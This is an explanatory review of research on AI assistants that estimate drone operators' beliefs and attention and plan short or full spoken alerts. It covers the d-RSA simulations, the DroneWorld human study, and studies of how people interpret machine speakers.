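A machine can reasonably estimate what a real person believes from a record of what they have been told. In their 2026 human study, Das and colleagues briefed each participant before every scene on either 75% or 30% of the coming problems. Before and after the scene, participants also marked which of 24 readings they thought were critical, and could answer "maybe". Their answers afterwards often disagreed with their clicks during the scene. A click shows what someone believes while acting, but a later answer also depends on memory. Even direct questions therefore measure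 belief imperfectly, and an assistant that relies on a briefing has to assume that the person listened and still remembers it.

Keeping a record of what someone could see is harder. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, tried this with a robot that follows a person around a house. In their simulated scenario, the parents come home to find most of the objects in the house moved. The robot keeps one map of where it has found things and another of where it thinks the person believes they are. Each time it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing and what route they have taken since it last saw them. It then updates the person's map with every object that was in their field of view along that route, unless a wall was in the way. All other objects on that map stay where they were.

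On average, the robot's estimate of where the person believed an object to be was off by about 0.36 metres. The error was no smaller when Kolb and colleagues gave the robot perfect information about the objects, the person's posture and their route. Some of the error came from the simulator. The researchers then had a language model choose which misplaced objects to mention when the person started a task such as cooking. When asked one way, the model mentioned only 41% of the relevant objects, and 77% of the objects it mentioned were relevant. When asked another way, it mentioned more of the relevant objects (86%), but only 56% of those it mentioned were relevant.

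These results generously assume that the simulated person correctly perceived everything in view. Real people often don't. They may fail to notice something in plain sight because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) proposes a way to represent the resulting false beliefs in formal logic, so that a robot could warn its human teammates about dangerous ones. Kolb and colleagues suggest a simpler improvement, which is to replace "seen" or "not seen" with a probability that depends on the viewing angle and how long the object was in view. However, they know of no data on what real people are aware of as they move around a home or workplace, and without it the probabilities are hard to set.

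### Attention

An operator can't watch every reading at once, so an assistant needs to predict which ones the operator won't be watching. Computational rationality is the theory that people act as well as their limited perception, memory, attention and time allow. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) applies it to how people use computers. The theory is closely related to resource-rationality, which underlies the "thought partners" of Collins and colleagues.

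If rotors hardly ever fail and the wind changes every few seconds, it makes sense for an operator to spend most glances on the wind, even if that means not looking at drone 1's rotor status for a minute. The theory also suggests that this operator is most likely to miss rare failures in readings that are seldom worth checking, so those failures are good candidates for an alert.

Researchers have used models of this kind to predict behaviour in tasks from typing to driving. But Das and colleagues note in the human study that the models mostly describe what one person does with a device. They are less informative about what happens when the device is also adapting to the person.

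Even when a machine knows what someone is attending to, it still has to decide whether to interrupt. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed a rule for email at Microsoft: interrupt when the expected cost of delay is greater than the expected cost of interruption. In a simplified form, the two costs are

cost of interruption = sum over states of attention of P(state | evidence) × cost of interrupting that state

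cost of delay = expected loss per minute × expected minutes until the person would look anyway.

A Bayesian model estimates whether a person is, for example, writing with full concentration, browsing or in a meeting. It uses evidence such as the person's calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office, keyboard and mouse activity, and the program in use.

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that someone is concentrating on writing, when an interruption causes a loss of 10 units, and a 30% chance that they are browsing, when it causes a loss of 2. The expected loss from interrupting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. An email then arrives with a 20% chance of being urgent. Each minute of delay loses 1 unit if the email is urgent and 0.05 if it is routine, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 a minute. If the person would normally check their email in 20 minutes, the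 expected loss is 4.8, and the system should wait. If they won't check for 40 minutes, it is 9.6, and the system should interrupt. If the chance of urgency is 60%, the expected loss over 20 minutes rises to 12.4, so the system should interrupt in that case too.

Several messages can also be combined into one alert. Three emails like the first would together lose 14.4 units over 20 minutes, which could justify a combined alert even if it were somewhat more distracting than an alert for one email.

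Horvitz and colleagues tested how well their system judged the importance of email. One of them rated 200 of the messages he had received over three days, and his ratings correlated with the system's estimates at 0.9. That is a good result, but it comes from one person and concerns the messages rather than the reader. An early version had been distributed widely within Microsoft, but the version that estimated attention and applied the full rule was still a testbed, and the researchers had built its model of attention by hand. They also said they still needed better ways to assess the harm done by an interruption. In a control room, someone would have to put a number on the harm from an unnoticed rotor failure, and the system's behaviour would depend heavily on that number.

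In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide when to draw an operator's attention to something. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The program chooses which of 32 readings from four delivery drones to highlight. Training it on real operators would have been slow, expensive and unsafe, so the team simulated the operator's gaze.

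At each step, a gaze model that they had adapted to monitoring screens gives a probability that the operator will look at each icon, with higher probabilities for highlighted ones. The simulation picks one icon at random according to these probabilities. The operator's belief about that reading becomes correct, and all the other beliefs stay as they were, so they become less accurate as the drones' readings change. The program then receives a reward, which is always zero or negative:

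reward = −(sum of importance × error in each belief) − 500 × (number of highlights showing).

A rotor has an importance of 100 and is either on (1) or off (0), so each step in which the operator doesn't know about a rotor failure adds a penalty of 100. Each step with a highlight on screen adds a penalty of 500. Even if the operator sees the highlight at once, showing it reduces the total penalty only if the operator would otherwise have taken more than five steps to notice the failure. Horvitz and colleagues described the same trade-off between delay and interruption, but this program learns from many simulated runs how long the operator is likely to take.

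The results are very preliminary. Klößner and colleagues describe examples of what the program did but do not measure how much it helped. In one example, drone 3 is in dangerous wind and its broken rotor has just started working again. The program highlights the rotor. The simulated operator looks first at the wind reading and then at the rotor, and the program removes the highlight. It does not highlight the wind reading, although the wind is still dangerous, because the operator has seen it. A simple rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds might have wasted the operator's attention on the wind. In other cases, the program failed to highlight something it probably should have.

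Klößner and colleagues say that the program's behaviour depends strongly on the simulated gaze and the penalty for highlighting. The program learns that highlights are hardly worth using if the simulated operator seldom looks at highlighted icons, and it may learn to use too many if the operator looks at them too readily. The researchers plan to test the program with real operators but have not yet done so.

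### What eye-tracking can show

An eye tracker could replace simulated gaze with measurements of where an operator is looking. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a tool that tracks military supervisors' gaze and shows a visual cue when they miss an important change. Twenty-five military students performed significantly better in a simulated intelligence task with the tool, and said in interviews that it was unobtrusive. However, those who looked longer and more often at the critical areas tended to perform worse. They may have been struggling to make sense of what they saw, but a correlation can't establish the reason. A system that treated long looks as a sign of good awareness would have misjudged these students.

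Looking at something is only the start of understanding it. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. An operator can read a battery level of 14% correctly without realising that the drone won't make it home. To test whether gaze predicts awareness, researchers therefore need a separate measure of awareness. In *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), participants wearing an augmented-reality headset gave cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) while keeping track of events around them. They counted as having good awareness of an event only if they had perceived it, understood it, and given a sensible account of their decision that matched what they had done.

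The headset also recorded pupil size and blinks, which researchers use as signs of workload, meaning how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Someone under a heavy workload may look at a warning without taking it in. But these signals are ambiguous too, since pupils react to light as well. The equipment can also be awkward to wear at work, so Kolb and colleagues preferred to rely on the robot's camera. From across a room, though, the camera could not reliably detect which way someone's head was turned, so they used the direction of the hips and shoulders.

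Gaze is probably better at showing what someone has missed than what they know. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an operator knows the battery is low. Of the operators who know, 95% have looked at the reading, and 40% of those who don't know have looked at it without taking it in. If an eye tracker records a look, the probability that the operator knows rises to 0.475 / 0.675, or about 70%. If it records no look, the probability falls to 0.025 / 0.325, or about 8%. These figures are invented, but the absence of a look will be stronger evidence than a look whenever people often look without understanding and seldom find out without looking. The difference would be smaller if operators also heard spoken alerts, since they could then know about the battery without looking at the reading.

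Das and colleagues suggest that their assistant could use eye-tracking to follow a user's attention in real time. With the invented figures, a look at the battery reading would correspond to a value of about 0.4 for *a* in their belief formula. The simulation by Klößner and colleagues in effect sets *a* to 1, because every look gives the operator a correct belief.

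## How does an assistant plan alerts for someone with little attention to spare?

An assistant with a good estimate of an operator's beliefs still has to decide which problem to mention first, how fully to describe it and when to speak. The basic RSA model helps with only part of this, because it finds the best words for a single message after someone chooses the topic. Das and colleagues extended RSA to a series of alerts in a changing world and called the result dynamic RSA, or d-RSA. Its full version, the pragmatic planner, reasons about the particular operator and plans the whole series in advance.

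### From an alert to a belief

At each short time step, the planner has the true value of every reading on every drone. A reading is critical when its value lies in a range the designers have marked as dangerous, such as a battery at 15% or less, or a rotor that is off. The planner also keeps an estimate of the operator's beliefs, with a probability for each possible value of each reading.

The assistant chooses from a fixed list of alerts, each with a duration and a set of readings it could refer to. In the simulation, "drone 4 battery level is low" fits one reading and takes three steps. "Battery" fits four readings and takes two steps, and a beep could mean anything but takes only one. The assistant can also stay silent, which spreads a little attention evenly over all the readings, to represent an operator who is scanning the screen or whose mind is wandering.

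The planner works out how the pragmatic listener would interpret each possible alert. The prior comes from what the operator currently expects to be critical. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 60% chance of dangerous wind at drone 2 and a 5% chance at each of the other three drones. They would take the alert "wind" to mean drone 2 with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8. An operator who considers all four drones equally likely to face dangerous wind would take it to mean drone 2 with probability 0.25.

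d-RSA also uses this probability as the operator's attention, *a*. If the operator is 80% likely to think the alert is about drone 2's wind, *a* for that reading is 0.8. Das and colleagues also considered a version in which the operator attends only to the most likely reading, but after looking at 12 trials they decided it was too restrictive. The simulated operator learned nothing about an ambiguous alert's other possible readings, so the assistant became too cautious about using such alerts.

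Attention then changes belief. The earlier formula gave the new belief in the true value. The general version covers every value *v* that a reading might have:

b_new(v) = a × T(v) + (1 − a) × b_old(v),

where T(v) is 1 if *v* is the true value and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the operator's belief in the true value is 0.2. With an attention of 0.9, it rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. With an attention of 0.5, it rises only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

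This rule overrates ambiguous alerts, because under it an alert can never make a belief less accurate. If the simulated operator thinks "battery" refers to drone 2 when it refers to drone 3, they learn the true state of drone 2's battery and miss the problem with drone 3. A real operator might also bring back drone 2 by mistake.

The last component is the reward, which scores the operator's beliefs at each step:

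reward at step t = sum, over all readings that are critical at t, of the operator's belief in the true value.

If two readings are critical and the operator's beliefs in their true values are 0.92 and 0.60, the reward is 1.52. Readings that aren't critical add nothing, so the reward doesn't drop if the operator wrongly thinks a healthy drone is in trouble. (Das and colleagues tried other rewards and rejected them.) The planner adds up the rewards for all the steps and picks the sequence of alerts with the highest total.

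### What a long alert blocks

A three-step alert occupies the channel for three steps, so the planner has to follow the first step with two blanks, which don't direct attention to anything. During that time, the operator's other beliefs don't improve, and any problem the operator is unaware of earns little or no reward. This lost time replaces the fixed penalty for each message in basic RSA, which is hard to set when rewards vary so much between scenes.

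In the wind and battery example from the beginning, suppose the wind around drone 2 is dangerous from step 1, drone 3's battery is low from step 2, and both problems last until step 7. Two operators each give the low battery a probability of 0.1. One expects the dangerous wind, giving it a probability of 0.6, while the other gives it 0.05, the same as for every other drone. The table compares two plans, ignoring the little that the operators would notice for themselves.

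| Plan | Operator who expects the wind | Operator who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Drone 2 wind", then "drone 3 battery" | 7 + 4.2 = 11.2 | 7 + 4.2 = 11.2 |
| "Wind", then "drone 3 battery" | 6.44 + 5.1 = 11.54 | 2.01 + 5.1 = 7.11 |

In each sum, the first number is the reward for the wind and the second is the reward for the battery. The full wind alert brings the belief about the wind to 1 for all seven steps, but the battery alert can't start until step 4. With the short alert, the battery alert can start at step 3. For the operator who expects the wind, the short alert lowers the wind reward only slightly, because it still raises the belief to 0.92. For the other operator, it raises the belief only to 0.29, which is far too low to justify starting the battery alert one step earlier.

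An assistant that considered only the current step would use the full wind alert with both operators, because that alert earns more at step 1. An assistant that planned ahead but assumed every operator had the same expectations would give "wind" a one-in-four chance of being understood, even with an operator who would understand it. To use the short alert well, the assistant has to plan ahead and know what the operator expects.

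The equations also contain a simplification that favours long alerts. The operator's belief changes at the first step of an alert, although a real listener would have to hear the whole sentence to learn everything in it.

### Other versions of RSA for several turns

Das and colleagues were not the first to let RSA run for more than one message. They build on Anderson, in *Tell Me Everything You Know* (2021), who modelled two people pooling what they know. Anderson represents their common ground as a set of probabilities, for example for which of four people they are talking about. After each remark, the common ground moves part of the way towards the listener's interpretation. Linglib's *Anderson (2021): Conversation Update for RSA*, a page of documentation for a library of linguistic models, writes the rule as

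new common ground = (1 − r) × old common ground + r × interpretation,

where r is a learning rate. Anderson mostly sets it at 0.2. If Nancy starts with a probability of 0.25 and the listener's interpretation of a remark gives her 0.5, the common ground moves to 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The d-RSA belief update has the same form, with attention in place of the learning rate, but it moves beliefs towards the truth. That makes sense if an alert prompts the operator to look at an accurate display. In Anderson's simulations, each speaker's only evidence is what the other says. If one is convinced that the person is Nancy and the other that it is Katie, both gradually become less sure. They also choose what to talk about by sampling from their own beliefs, without planning ahead.

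*Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018) did include planning. In its game, one player sees a letter on each object and the other sees a digit, and they have to find the one object with, say, a B and a 2. On each turn, a player sends one or two words or clicks on an object. In one example, the player who sees the letters says "square", knowing that she can suggest something else later if the square is wrong. The other player sees that the square has the wrong digit and answers "circle". She can now rule out the square, because her partner would have clicked on it if it had been right.

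Khani and colleagues collected 1,680 games from 168 pairs of people. Their model predicted the players' choices better with both planning and reasoning about the partner than with either one removed. This is some evidence that people plan ahead when they choose their words, at least in a slow game with nothing else to watch. Using the whole conversation improved the model's predictions for longer games but made them worse for shorter ones.

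Collaborative RSA, by Estienne and colleagues, is designed for conversations in which each side knows something the other doesn't, such as a patient's symptoms and a doctor's medical knowledge. Each side keeps track of the likely answer to their shared question and of what the other probably knows. In 500 simulated rounds of a card game similar to Khani's, agents that used the model found the right card more often than agents that used simpler versions of it. But the model assumes that neither the answer nor what each side privately knows changes during the conversation. Estienne and colleagues think a similar procedure could handle changing facts, but leave that for later work.

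The facts also stay fixed in Cooperative RSA, a game in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Each turn, the speaker reveals one feature of a target object, and the listener replies with the objects that still fit.

None of these models would suit the drone operator, whose drones lose battery power while the assistant is talking. The pragmatic planner handles a changing world and limited speaking time, but it does not handle two-way conversation. Its operator only listens, so it cannot use a reply such as "which drone?", which would immediately show that a short alert had failed.

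### How it did in 800 simulated scenes

Das and colleagues tested d-RSA in 800 simulated scenes, each with four drones and seven time steps. Every drone had six readings: battery, altitude, wind speed, distance, rotor and no-fly zone. In each scene, two to four of the 24 readings became critical, either all at once or up to three steps apart. The simulated operators began with a 10%, 25%, 50% or 80% chance of being right about the critical readings, and they also differed in how well they knew the others.

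Four versions of the assistant each handled every scene, for a total of 3,200 runs. The first, basic d-RSA, chose the best alert for the current step and assumed that the operator considered all 24 readings equally likely to be the subject of the alert. The second added the operator's own priors, the third added planning, and the fourth, the pragmatic planner, added both.

In scenario A, one of four examples that Das and colleagues describe in detail, the operator expects the first two problems but not the last two.

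| Step | New problem | Basic d-RSA | Pragmatic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Silence | Silence |
| 2 | Drone 2 distance | "Drone 2 distance" | Beep |
| 3 | Drone 3 altitude | (blocked) | "Altitude" |
| 4 | Drone 3 distance | (blocked) | (blocked) |
| 5 | Drone 4 no-fly zone | "Drone 3 altitude" | "Drone 3 distance" |
| 6 | None | (blocked) | (blocked) |
| 7 | None | (blocked) | (blocked) |
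| Total reward | | 9.65 | 12.29 |

Basic d-RSA uses all its speaking time on the two problems the operator already expects. The planner covers both with a beep and one word, which leaves time for a full alert about drone 3's distance, though neither method has time to name the no-fly zone. The planner's total is 27% higher than basic d-RSA's. If all four problems last until step 7, an operator who knew about each one immediately would earn 18, so the planner reaches 68% of the maximum and basic d-RSA reaches 54%.

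In scenario C, drone 1's battery becomes critical at step 1, and drone 2's rotor, altitude and no-fly zone problems become critical at steps 2, 3 and 4. Basic d-RSA gives full alerts for the battery and the altitude and ends with a beep, so it never names the rotor. The planner gives the alerts "battery", "drone 2 rotor" and "altitude", in that order, and scores 19.08 compared with 13.74 for basic d-RSA. It uses the shorter alerts, "battery" and "altitude", for problems that the operator knows more about. But its altitude alert comes at step 6, two steps later than with basic d-RSA. The plan depends on the operator being aware of the altitude problem in the meantime, which is dangerous if the planner's estimate of the operator's beliefs is wrong.

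Das and colleagues picked these examples to show where the planner does well, so the gains are not typical. Across all the scenes, the planner received more reward than every other version. In a regression on total reward, the coefficient was 0.31 for planning and 0.22 for user priors. Having both added another 0.05, a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.019). Das and colleagues write in their summary that effectiveness "depends crucially" on the combination, yet most of the gain came from each part separately. This is plausible, since planning can improve the order of alerts even for an unknown operator, and priors can indicate which problem the operator is missing even without planning.

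The planner's advantage was greatest in scenes with many problems or problems close together. User priors helped most when operators started out well informed, because a well-informed operator can work out the full meaning of more short alerts.

The planner also used the lowest proportion of full alerts, and it was the only version whose alerts became less specific as operators knew more. The two versions that didn't plan ahead tended to use full alerts, which is consistent with the wind example.

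Das and colleagues measured delay for problems that the operator probably didn't know about. They counted the steps from the start of each problem to the first alert that should have improved the operator's belief about it, and counted seven if there was no such alert. The planner had the shortest delays, followed by the version with priors alone and then the version with planning alone. Knowing what people believed therefore mattered more than planning ahead for warning them promptly about surprises, although planning had the larger effect on total reward.

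The researchers also tested whether each version warned sooner about unexpected problems than about expected ones. Only the planner showed a statistically significant difference, but it did not differ significantly from the version with priors alone (p = 0.12). The simulation therefore doesn't establish that an assistant needs planning to warn sooner about unexpected problems.

### What the simulation takes for granted

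The planner was almost certain to come first, because it searches all the allowed sequences for the one with the highest reward, and Das and colleagues compared the versions by that same reward. As long as all four versions are scored on the same simulated operator, none can beat the planner. The useful results are how large its advantage was and in which scenes.

The planner knew in advance the operator's exact starting beliefs and how every reading would change over the next seven steps. In scenario B, four problems begin together at step 3. Basic d-RSA stays silent for two steps, while the planner begins at step 1 with a full alert about drone 4's altitude, which is nearly critical. The planner scores 11.24 and basic d-RSA 5.29, the largest gain in the four examples. In a real control room, the altitude might recover, making the early alert a false alarm that delayed other messages.

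For simplicity, simulated operators never forget what they have learned, although it may go out of date. Das and colleagues considered an update rule in which old beliefs fade, but it needed several extra settings that were hard to estimate. The model also treats all critical readings as equally urgent, so a slowly draining battery counts as much as a rotor that has just failed. The researchers suggest adding levels of urgency. The planner can choose only from a hand-written list of alerts.

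Searching every possible sequence of alerts takes a lot of computation. Suppose the list contains 24 full alerts of three steps, six short ones of two steps, and a beep and a silence of one step each. There are then about 21,000 ways to fill seven steps, and about 790 million ways to fill fourteen. Das and colleagues gave each computing job at least 30 processor cores and 640 GB of memory, probably in part because they recorded the operator's beliefs along every sequence. They searched exhaustively to find the best possible reward in each scene. For practical use they suggest Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of promising sequences and would not always find the best one.

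The largest assumption is that people interpret alerts as the equations predict. A simulated operator who hears "battery" always combines the word with the right prior and never wonders whether the assistant forgot to name the drone. Das and colleagues question this assumption themselves in their 2026 study of 114 people, some of whom worked with the same unchanged planner.

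## Do people understand a machine that leaves things unsaid?

Real people may be less willing than the simulated operators to use what they already expect to fill in what a short alert leaves out, especially when the alert comes from a machine.

### What people expect of a machine speaker

In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that ChatGPT had chosen the messages in a reference game. On one trial, participants saw a red square, a red circle and a third object, and received the message "red". They knew that ChatGPT could also have sent "green", "circle" or "triangle", but had no message for squares or for blue. A speaker who meant the red circle could have said "circle", so "red" probably meant the square. Participants divided 100 points among the objects to show how likely they thought it was that ChatGPT meant each one.

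On trials like this, they gave the intended object 60.4 points on average. In an earlier run of the same game, participants gave it 70.8 points when they thought another adult had sent the message and 56.8 when they thought a four-year-old had. Someone who took "red" literally would give each red object 50. So people read ChatGPT's messages more like a child's than an adult's.

Yet when the researchers explained the reasoning afterwards and asked whether ChatGPT could reason that way, the average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most participants who answered 5 had interpreted its messages more or less literally. Mayn and colleagues suggest that some participants hadn't seen the reasoning themselves until the questionnaire explained it. Half of the 40 described their own answer as a guess between two objects. Others may have believed that ChatGPT could pick the most helpful message but not assumed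 that it would. The researchers had said only that it generated the messages, which gave participants little reason to treat it as a partner. In another team's study, people considered a computer's viewpoint less than a person's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal.

The study was small, and its participants had little experience with ChatGPT. The cover story mentioned version 3.5, which is long out of date. The figures for the adult and child speakers came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the three speakers.

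*Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025) reports that earlier experiment in full. Its cover story had the children writing to an alien, which may have affected the answers. A second experiment with 160 people left the alien out. The gap between adult and child speakers remained, but it shrank from about 13 points to about 7.

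To represent what a listener believes about a speaker, they add a weight λ to the RSA model. At λ = 1, the listener is sure that the speaker always picks the clearest message, and at λ = 0, that the speaker picks any true message at random. If both red objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability that "red" means the square is

P(square | "red") = 1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ).

The formula gives 1 when λ is 1, 0.8 when λ is 0.5, and 0.67 when λ is 0. It never goes below 0.67 because even a random speaker would always say "red" for the square, which has no other message, but would say it only half the time for the circle. The average of 60 for ChatGPT is below this minimum, so low confidence in ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation. Some participants must have ignored the alternative messages altogether. Mayn and colleagues expected some people to do this whoever the speaker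 was.

People's beliefs about a machine can also help a pragmatic assistant. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, gave people spoken instructions that made sense from either their own viewpoint or their partner's. Participants chose their own viewpoint more often with a computer than with a person, and more often with a modern computer than with an outdated one. They seem to have expected a capable machine to adapt to them. An assistant that shortens alerts for a particular listener needs the listener to have this expectation.

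How people explain an omission also matters. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review an experiment in which someone looks into a refrigerator and says "there are bananas and apples" without mentioning the pears. Participants judged the speaker unable, rather than unwilling, to mention the pears about twice as often when the speaker was not a native speaker.

Wu and Cai explain such results by the listener's beliefs about how reliably a speaker's words match what the speaker means and how much the speaker knows. In one of their illustrations, a reliable speaker's words favour one meaning over another by about 70 to 1, while the same words from an unreliable speaker favour it by only about 4 to 1. If the listener had considered the other meaning ten times as likely beforehand, they would still accept the first meaning from the reliable speaker, at odds of 7 to 1, but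 would favour the other meaning, at 2.5 to 1, if the speaker were unreliable.

People may tend to trust a language model's grammar but not its knowledge. Brain recordings described in *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024) are consistent with this. Readers' brains reacted less strongly to nonsensical words, and more strongly to grammatical errors, when the readers thought a language model had written the text.

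A listener who doubts a speaker's knowledge may also take an odd remark for a mistake. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed 59 people short dialogues in which, for example, one speaker has eaten fried chicken all day and the other replies, "You ate so healthily!" Participants who thought a person had replied classed 842 replies as irony and 177 as misunderstandings. Those who thought an AI companion had replied classed 634 as irony and 455 as misunderstandings. Irony was still the most common interpretation, but participants suspected a misunderstanding far more often when they thought the speaker was an AI. Wu and Cai warn that such findings may soon be out of date, because people's beliefs should change as the models improve.

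Understanding a drone alert requires less of the listener than the game with ChatGPT did. Participants in the game had to think about messages the speaker had not sent, whereas an operator who has heard in a briefing that drone 3's battery will fail only has to remember it. If Wu and Cai are right, a listener who doubts the speaker's wording relies even more on such expectations. Some doubt about the machine might therefore do little harm, provided the expectation is correct and the operator still acts on the alert.

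### The DroneWorld study

In 2026, Das and colleagues ran the first human study of the pragmatic planner. They analysed data from 114 participants, of whom 58 worked with the planner and 56 with the full-report baseline, an assistant that names all problems in full, in the order they arise. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

Participants supervised four delivery drones in a simulation called DroneWorld. They watched a grid of 24 numbers that changed every 2.25 seconds and had to click on any number that became critical. Three or four problems arose during each seven-step scene. The grid had no colours or highlighting, so participants could find a problem only by reading the numbers or understanding a spoken alert.

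Each participant went through 20 scenes in random order, ten after a briefing on about 75% of the coming problems and ten after a briefing on about 30%. Their answers before each scene showed that they remembered the briefing about nine times out of ten.

Alerts took as many steps as in the simulation, so neither assistant had time to describe everything. The table shows what they did in two of the scenes.

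| Problems, in order of appearance | Pragmatic planner | Full-report baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 battery (briefed), drone 3 wind (briefed), drone 3 distance, drone 4 altitude (briefed) | "Battery", "drone 3 distance", "altitude" | "Drone 1 battery", "drone 3 wind", beep |
| Drone 2 distance (briefed), drone 3 rotor, drone 4 wind | "Drone 3 rotor", "drone 4 wind" | "Drone 2 distance", "drone 3 rotor" |

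In the first scene, participants know about most of the problems, and the planner shortens two alerts to make room for a full one about the unexpected problem. In the second, they know about only one problem, so the planner leaves that one out and describes the other two in full.

The researchers had prepared these alerts in advance from the planner's output, and everyone with the same assistant heard the same alerts in a given scene. Neither assistant reacted to participants' clicks. The planner's estimate of what participants knew was accurate by design, except where they had forgotten the briefing.

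### More problems caught

Participants caught 85.8% of problems when working with the planner, compared with 78.5% with the baseline (p = 0.003). They were also better at telling real problems from harmless readings, with no reliable sign that they were just clicking more readily. Most of the improvement came in scenes where they had little advance knowledge.

| Briefing | Planner | Baseline | Difference |
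|---|---|---|---|
| Covered about 30% of problems | 86.0% | 74.5% | 11.5 points |
| Covered about 75% of problems | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 points (not significant) |

Speed followed the same pattern. In poorly briefed scenes, the typical participant found a problem about half a second sooner with the planner. In well-briefed scenes, the difference was 47 milliseconds, which could easily be chance.

The two assistants spent about the same amount of time speaking, but the planner alerted people to 94.1% of the problems that the briefing had not covered, compared with 38.3% for the baseline. For problems that the briefing had covered, the planner's rate was 55.4% and the baseline's was 75.0%. About a quarter of the baseline's full alerts came after participants had clicked on the problem, compared with only 6% of the planner's.

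The baseline also ran out of time for late problems. It covered none of those that began at the fourth or fifth step, while the planner covered 83.2%. Participants caught 89.5% of these late problems with the planner and 47.3% with the baseline. The difference is large, but it comes from only six different problems that many people saw.

After each scene, participants said whether the assistant had been helpful. They said yes for 92.9% of scenes with the planner and 83.8% with the baseline, and the gap widened over the session. In a questionnaire at the end, people with the planner agreed more that it had told them what they needed to know, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. They did not report reliably more mental effort or frustration, although a sample of this size could have missed a modest difference. They also did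 not rate the planner as reliably more competent or trustworthy.

Individual comments were mixed. One participant liked working things out because "it helps me feel like I have accomplished something on my own". Another complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

### How well people understood the short alerts

After 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones, participants found a problem the alert could refer to by the end of the scene, a small but statistically significant difference. Their first click after a short alert was correct 92.7% of the time. Das and colleagues calculate that someone relying only on the literal message would have been right 29.0% of the time.

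That comparison makes the use of prior knowledge look stronger than it was, because participants also had the screen. Someone who hears "battery" can click on the lowest of the four battery levels shown without remembering the briefing, so the display probably helped participants a good deal. Their expectations still mattered after the researchers accounted for the displayed values. Each step up from "no" to "maybe" to "yes" in participants' answers before the scene raised by 58% the odds that they would click on that reading first.

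Short alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average and full ones 2.8. People took 620 milliseconds longer to find the right number after the end of a short alert than after the end of a full one, because they had to work out what the short one meant. But the short alerts ended 1,148 milliseconds earlier, so people were still about half a second faster when timed from the start of the alert. They answered more than a quarter of the alerts of each kind before the assistant had finished speaking.

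The half-second advantage of short alerts may not come entirely from their length. The planner mostly shortens alerts about problems that people expect, which may be easier to find however the assistant describes them. Supporting this, people responded faster to the baseline's full alerts than to the planner's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for whether the briefing had covered the problem. The preregistered analysis of response times also found no reliable difference between the planner's short and full alerts.

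Accuracy fell as a message covered more problems. The overall figure of 95.3% hides this because it counts an alert as understood if the participant found any one of the problems it could mean. For each problem that a message could refer to, participants' success rate was:

- 97.3% after a full alert
- 88.8% after a short alert that could refer to one problem
- 82.4% after one that could refer to two
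- 72.7% after one that could refer to three

When the single word "battery" could refer to two failing batteries, people found both 70% of the time. That rate may be good for one word if the second battery would otherwise have gone unmentioned, but it would be poor if missing either battery meant losing a drone.

These results don't contradict the experiment with ChatGPT. Das and colleagues told participants that the assistant was there to help them, and that "Mission Control" had given both of them the same briefing. This is much closer to the collaborative setting in which Mayn and colleagues thought people might interpret a machine more generously. The drone task also depended more on expectations than on reasoning about unsent messages. But no group thought a person was giving the alerts, so the study can't show whether people would have understood the same words better from a human colleague.

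### Why the well informed gained so little

Das and colleagues predicted that good briefings would help people more with the planner than with the baseline. The simulation results matched this prediction, but the results with real people were the opposite.

The alert schedules suggest why. Each set of ten scenes contained 35 problems. In the poorly briefed scenes, the baseline left 15 of them with neither a briefing nor an alert, and the planner left 2. In the well-briefed scenes, the baseline left 6 and the planner none. Well-briefed people already knew about many of the problems that the baseline skipped and could find them without an alert, so the planner had less room to improve. The simulation also compared the planner with other versions of d-RSA, which were harder to beat than an assistant that reports everything in order.

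Some of the difference could come from the scenes. Everyone got the same briefing for a given scene, so the well-briefed and poorly briefed results come from different scenes. This doesn't affect the overall comparison between assistants, because both groups saw all 20 scenes.

The researchers had also predicted that people would understand the situation better after working with the planner. But when participants marked the critical readings at the end of a scene, they were about equally accurate with either assistant. Many people may have forgotten each problem as soon as they clicked on it. One participant who used the planner said that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Or they may have responded to each alert without forming an overall picture of the scene. Das and colleagues can't tell which, and suggest asking people about a problem immediately after they click on it.

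If nobody needs the information later, catching the problem in time may be enough. But an operator handing over to a colleague needs to know which drones are in trouble and what has already happened. The study offers no evidence that the planner helps operators keep track of this.

### Was it the short alerts that helped?

The planner differed from the baseline in which problems it mentioned, when it mentioned them and how fully. Das and colleagues acknowledge that these varied together, so the experiment shows that the planner's approach as a whole beat the baseline, but not that short alerts caused the improvement.

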